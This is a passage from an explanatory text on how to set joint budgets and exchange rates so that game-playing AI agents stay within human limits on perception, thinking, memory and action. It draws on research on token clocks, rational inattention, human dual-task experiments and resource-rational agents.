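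$$n_{\text{look}}\,t_{\text{look}} + n_{\text{think}}\,t_{\text{think}} + n_{\text{act}}\,t_{\text{act}} \le T.$$

Each $n$ is the number of looks, steps of thought or actions, each $t$ is how long one of them takes, and $T$ is the time available. The exchange rates are now set by these durations. The software makes each operation last as long as it should while the game continues, so it doesn't have to refuse any. An agent that thinks too long misses its chance to act.

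*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses the tokens a language model writes as the clock. Its games move on after a fixed number of tokens, between 4,000 and 32,000, whether or not the model has chosen an action. In Snake, a snake without new instructions keeps going straight. Counting tokens gives the same result on fast and slow hardware, but a token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model. Wen and colleagues warn that comparisons between models may be unfair.

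A clock makes channels compete only if the agent has to do one thing at a time. Wen and colleagues' agent, AgileThinker, runs two models in parallel. One plans without interruption, while the other reads the unfinished plan near the end of each game step and picks a move. As the time per step shrank from 32,000 tokens to 4,000, the average score of an agent that only planned fell from 0.92 to 0.05, while AgileThinker's fell from 0.90 to 0.58. Running the models in parallel is a good way to build a responsive agent, but it partly avoids the trade-off that the clock was supposed to impose. A designer who wanted a joint budget would have to count both models' tokens against it.

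Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on such a clock. These are its scores on unseen versions of the Snake tasks it had trained on, with each row adding one change to the training:

| Training | 200 tokens per step | 100 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The game waits for the model | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
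| The game doesn't wait | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| New observations arrive while the model thinks | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| The clock speeds up gradually during training | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

The model in the first row was trained without the clock, and the model in the second row was trained for equally long with the clock running. The difference between their scores is good evidence that agents adapt to a shared limit on thinking and acting. The scores don't show how the second model adapted. It may have thought less before each move, chosen better moments to think, or learned to think more concisely.

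Schneider and colleagues also trained a model with something close to a separate cap. It had to stop thinking and act once it had used up the tokens for one game step, so it could never give up a move to think longer. When the clock sped up from 400 tokens per step to 50, this model lost 43% of its reward on the training tasks across Frogger and Snake, while the model with all three changes lost 18%. Being able to skip moves to think longer may have helped, but the comparison doesn't separate that effect from those of the other changes.

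Only the tokens that the model writes advance the game clock, so looking takes no game time. A designer who wanted looking to compete with thinking and acting would have to make each observation use up tokens or time.

### A limit in bits

A joint budget could also be measured in information, which is a more abstract unit. The economist Christopher Sims proposed that people ignore much of the information available to them because they can process only so much of it, which is called *rational inattention*. Sims (2005), *Rational inattention*, describes this capacity as "unitary", meaning that a person has one pool to divide among everything worth knowing.

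*Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (2025) gives a version of Sims's problem for a finite number of situations and actions. In slightly simpler notation, the agent chooses its policy to solve

$$\max_{P} \sum_{\omega,a} \mu(\omega)\,P(a\mid\omega)\,u(a,\omega) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{\omega,a} \mu(\omega)\,P(a\mid\omega)\log_2\frac{P(a\mid\omega)}{P(a)} \le C.$$

Here $\omega$ is the situation, $\mu(\omega)$ is its probability, and $u(a,\omega)$ is the value of action $a$ in that situation. The policy is $P(a\mid\omega)$, $P(a)$ is how often the agent takes action $a$ overall, and $C$ is the capacity in bits. The sum on the right is the *mutual information* between situations and actions, which measures how much knowing the situation reduces uncertainty about the action.

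Suppose an opponent launches one of four equally likely attacks, each requiring a different defence. An agent that always responds correctly uses 2 bits, and one that ignores the attack uses none. With a limit of 1 bit, the best policy chooses the right defence about 81% of the time and each wrong one about 6% of the time. A limit in bits therefore makes the agent err at random. *Random Discrete Adjustment* (2017) shows that random choice is a general consequence of penalising the use of information.

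A designer can enforce the limit by passing everything the agent sees through a message with $2^k$ possible values, which can carry at most $k$ bits. This is stricter than the formula for a single decision. With a one-bit message, the agent can learn only which pair of attacks it faces, so it picks the right defence half the time. Alternatively, the designer can estimate the mutual information over many games and penalise it in training. *Rationally inattentive control of Markov processes* (2015) works out the theory for agents that act repeatedly, by adding a limit on mutual information to the problem of finding the best policy.

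Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, also charge for information instead of capping it. Their agent starts from a default behaviour $p_0$ and chooses new probabilities $p$ to maximise

$$\sum_x p(x)\left[U(x) - \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)}\right],$$

where $x$ is an option, $U(x)$ is its value, and $1/\beta$ is the price of one unit of information. The best choice is $p(x) \propto p_0(x)\,e^{\beta U(x)}$. With two options worth 1 and 0 and no initial preference, an agent with $\beta = 1$ picks the better one 73% of the time, and one with $\beta = 3$ picks it 95% of the time. As $\beta$ grows, the agent approaches perfect choice, and at $\beta = 0$ it never departs from its default. (If the default is an imitation of human play, the cost is the stricter version of the KL penalty.)

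A joint budget would still need exchange rates even if every channel were measured in bits. Ortega and Braun point out that fixing one bit takes different amounts of work in different devices. A coin showing heads or tails and a train facing north or south each store one bit, but turning the train round takes much more energy. Sims gives a similar warning about information that has to be bought. A clinical trial of a new drug and a glance outside to check for rain can each yield one bit, if the two possible answers are equally likely, but the trial is far more expensive.

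Planning is especially hard to convert into bits. A choice among four moves uses at most 2 bits, whether the agent guesses or searches fifty moves ahead. Genewein, Leibfried and colleagues (2015), in *Bounded Rationality, Abstraction, and Hierarchical Decision-Making*, relate bits to computation using an agent that draws options at random from its default behaviour until it accepts one. Each extra bit doubles the minimum number of draws it needs on average. However, few game-playing agents search this way, and a trained network may find the same move in one pass.

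Genewein and colleagues put separate penalties on the information processed for perception and for action. They calculate the best behaviour for an animal that hunts small and medium-sized prey and flees from large predators. When the penalty on action is low, the animal hunts small and medium-sized prey differently and perceives the differences that matter for doing so. When that penalty is ten times higher, it hunts both the same way and stops telling them apart. Perception and action are therefore complements in this example. The result comes from solving equations, not from training an agent, but it shows that raising the penalty on one channel can reduce the use of another even when each has its own penalty.

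### Estimating prices from people

The most direct way to find an exchange rate that keeps an agent within the human feasible set is to have people use two channels at once and vary the demands. A researcher could ask players to act at several fixed rates and test how well they plan at each. In the example, someone who acts at 3 can plan at 2, and someone who acts at 2 can plan at 3, so the exchange rate is one unit of planning per unit of action.

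Researchers can also let people choose between tasks. In *Towards a common code for difficulty*, Feghhi, Franchak and Rosenbaum (2021) asked 42 students to memorise a list of digits and carry an empty box through a doorway. Each time, the students chose between a wide doorway and a narrow one, each with its own list of six to eight digits. The researchers adjusted the narrow doorway's width for each student so that the student would bump into it about half the time.

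When both lists had seven digits, the students chose the wide doorway 77% of the time. When the wide doorway came with one more digit, they chose it 45% to 49% of the time. They were almost indifferent between squeezing through the narrow doorway and memorising one more digit, and the fitted exchange rate was 0.95 digits. An earlier experiment, with a narrow doorway that people rarely bumped into, gave a rate of 0.55 digits.

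In a second experiment, Feghhi and colleagues tested what people could do rather than what they preferred, by telling them which doorway and list to take. With six, seven and eight digits to remember, people bumped into the narrow doorway in 31%, 29% and 33% of trials, so remembering more hardly affected their walking. Their recall errors were 4 to 9 percentage points more common with the narrow doorway than with the wide one. The exchange rate of 0.95 digits describes how people weigh the two kinds of effort, but a joint budget that applied this rate to an agent wouldn't reproduce how much the two tasks interfere with each other.

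Time is easier to measure than preference, and a joint budget set in units of time needs no other measurement. But time is an incomplete measure of how demanding an action is. Feghhi and colleagues note that running at top speed for 10 minutes is harder than walking for 11, yet an agent limited only by time would choose the run.

Even a well-measured exchange rate may apply only to the people and conditions it came from. Clicking takes more thought for a beginner than for a professional, so a rate measured on beginners would deduct too much per click from the budget of an agent meant to match a professional. The rate can also change within one person. In the block-copying experiment, each extra block took more looking time the more blocks people were already remembering, so the designer would need a rate for memory that rises as the agent uses more of it.

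Nobody knows how much computation, measured in tokens or network operations, corresponds to a second of a human player's thought, and the answer probably differs between kinds of thinking. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026), a survey, cites work showing that the resources needed to process information depend on the architecture that represents it. The unit isn't settled either. *Attention elasticities and invariant information costs* (2021) replaces Sims's measure of information with a different one.

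Memory and planning are also hard to measure. A designer can count searches by a separate planning program, but a network may have learned during training to make moves that would otherwise require a search, and the count would then be zero. The size of a network's memory is also not a measure of how much useful information it holds. Models of humans offer little to borrow from because, according to *More Than Irrational* (2025), earlier models of people as rational agents with limited resources have rarely treated limited memory in a general form.

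### Agents with fitted prices

A designer can avoid measuring each exchange rate directly by training agents under many sets of rates and keeping the rates that produce the most human-like behaviour. Researchers do something similar when they build *resource-rational* agents. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) explains that resource-rational analysis includes a penalty for using mental resources in the agent's utility function. *Computationally rational* agents similarly choose the best behaviour available to them within human-like limits.

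Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Errors in Touchscreen Typing*, built one such agent, Typoist, which types on a simulated phone. It controls where to look and where to move its finger. Its reward is

$$R = (1 - \mathrm{Err}^{\alpha}) - w\,t,$$

where $\mathrm{Err}$ is the error rate, $\alpha$ sets how much errors matter, $t$ is the time taken, and $w$ is the price of time. Moving the finger more slowly makes it more accurate, and proofreading for longer catches more mistakes, so both compete for the same time. Typoist's memory also fades the longer it goes without checking the text.

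Shi and colleagues fitted the agent's abilities to different groups of people. These are the results when nobody could correct mistakes, with the human average first and Typoist's second:

| Group | Words per minute | Wrong letters | Extra letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young adults | 29.4 / 29.6 | 3.5% / 2.5% | 0.3% / 0.4% |
| People with Parkinson's disease | 19.8 / 16.2 | 12.4% / 12.9% | 6.6% / 2.8% |
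| Elderly people | 4.7 / 5.6 | 5.8% / 4.8% | 4.6% / 0.5% |

The agent matches the young adults well but produces far too few extra letters for the other two groups. The good matches are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers chose the settings to make the agent resemble these people. They also had to refit the agent for each group, which suggests that no single set of limits would describe all typists.

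Lorenz, Konzack and colleagues (2026) penalised looking more explicitly in CR-Eyes, an agent for Atari games. They let it see one of 25 parts of the screen at a time and remember the last four it saw, and penalised it for pausing the game and for large eye movements. They tried many combinations of these penalties and picked the ones that best matched human data. In normal play, the agent's scores came fairly close to those of non-expert humans in two games (495 against 620 in *Asterix*, and 5,112 against 6,087 in *H.E.R.O.*) but not in *Seaquest*, where it scored 20 against 156.

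But the agent spent its time differently from people. People mostly paused in complex situations, while CR-Eyes paused shortly before losing. It often looked at empty parts of the screen and missed approaching enemies. So exchange rates that give an agent roughly human scores can still leave it dividing its attention in inhuman ways. In *Asterix*, its scores were also far from human. With pausing allowed, people in another dataset averaged 135,000 points, while CR-Eyes reached only 619. Lorenz and colleagues suspect that their learning method is part of the problem, because it doesn't build a model of how the game works.

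A more demanding test is to change the budget and see whether the agent and people adjust in the same way. Bai (2026) did this for reading in *A Resource-Rational Principle for Modeling Visual Attention Control*. The agent tries to understand a text while being penalised for time and eye movements. Its eyesight and memory are limited, and it never trained on human eye movements. Bai gave both people and the agent 30, 60 or 90 seconds. With less time, both read faster, skipped more words, went back less often and understood less. The agent also matched individual readers' sequences of eye movements more closely than earlier models did.

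This is evidence that an agent with a shared time limit can trade one channel for another in the same direction as people do. It doesn't determine the exchange rates, because Bai can reproduce a fast or a careful reader by adjusting eyesight, memory or sensitivity to cost, and more than one combination might fit the same person.

### Adding a ceiling to each channel

A joint budget with correct exchange rates can still allow a superhuman level in one channel. The budget $a + p \le 5$ permits $a = 5$ with no planning, although the person in the example can't act above 4. Because the game rewarded both channels equally, the agent didn't choose this. If each unit of action is initially worth 20 instead of 12, so that $U = 20a + 12p - a^2 - p^2 - ap$, the agent uses its whole budget on action.

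The designer can prevent this by combining the budget with a ceiling of 4 on each channel. The agent then acts at 4, plans at 1, and performs at 71 instead of 75. Together, the ceilings and the budget allow exactly the human feasible set. The ceiling on action still causes substitution, raising planning from 0 to 1, but a person can manage the new combination.

Ceilings don't correct a wrong exchange rate. When the budget counted planning at half its true rate in the original game, the agent acted at 3 and planned at 4. Both levels were within the ceilings, but the true total of 7 was still more than any person could reach.

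The hybrid also doesn't limit a channel that the designer has left out. Sims calls a similar mistake in economic models a "back-door" information flow. Some models restrict what people can learn from most sources but let them observe market prices perfectly, which amounts to giving them unlimited capacity. A game-playing agent would have the same kind of back door if every look at the screen counted against its budget but it also received exact unit positions as text that didn't count. The hybrid does help with channels that are easy to limit but hard to set an exchange rate for. A designer who can't say how many clicks a unit of memory is worth can still delete everything the agent saw more than a minute ago.

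The hybrid also requires more measurements. For six channels, separate caps require six numbers, while a hybrid requires twelve: six ceilings, five exchange rates and the size of the budget. If people have several partly separate resources, as Wickens proposed, a single budget isn't enough. The designer might need one budget for choosing and planning and another for moving the hand, with each click drawing on both.
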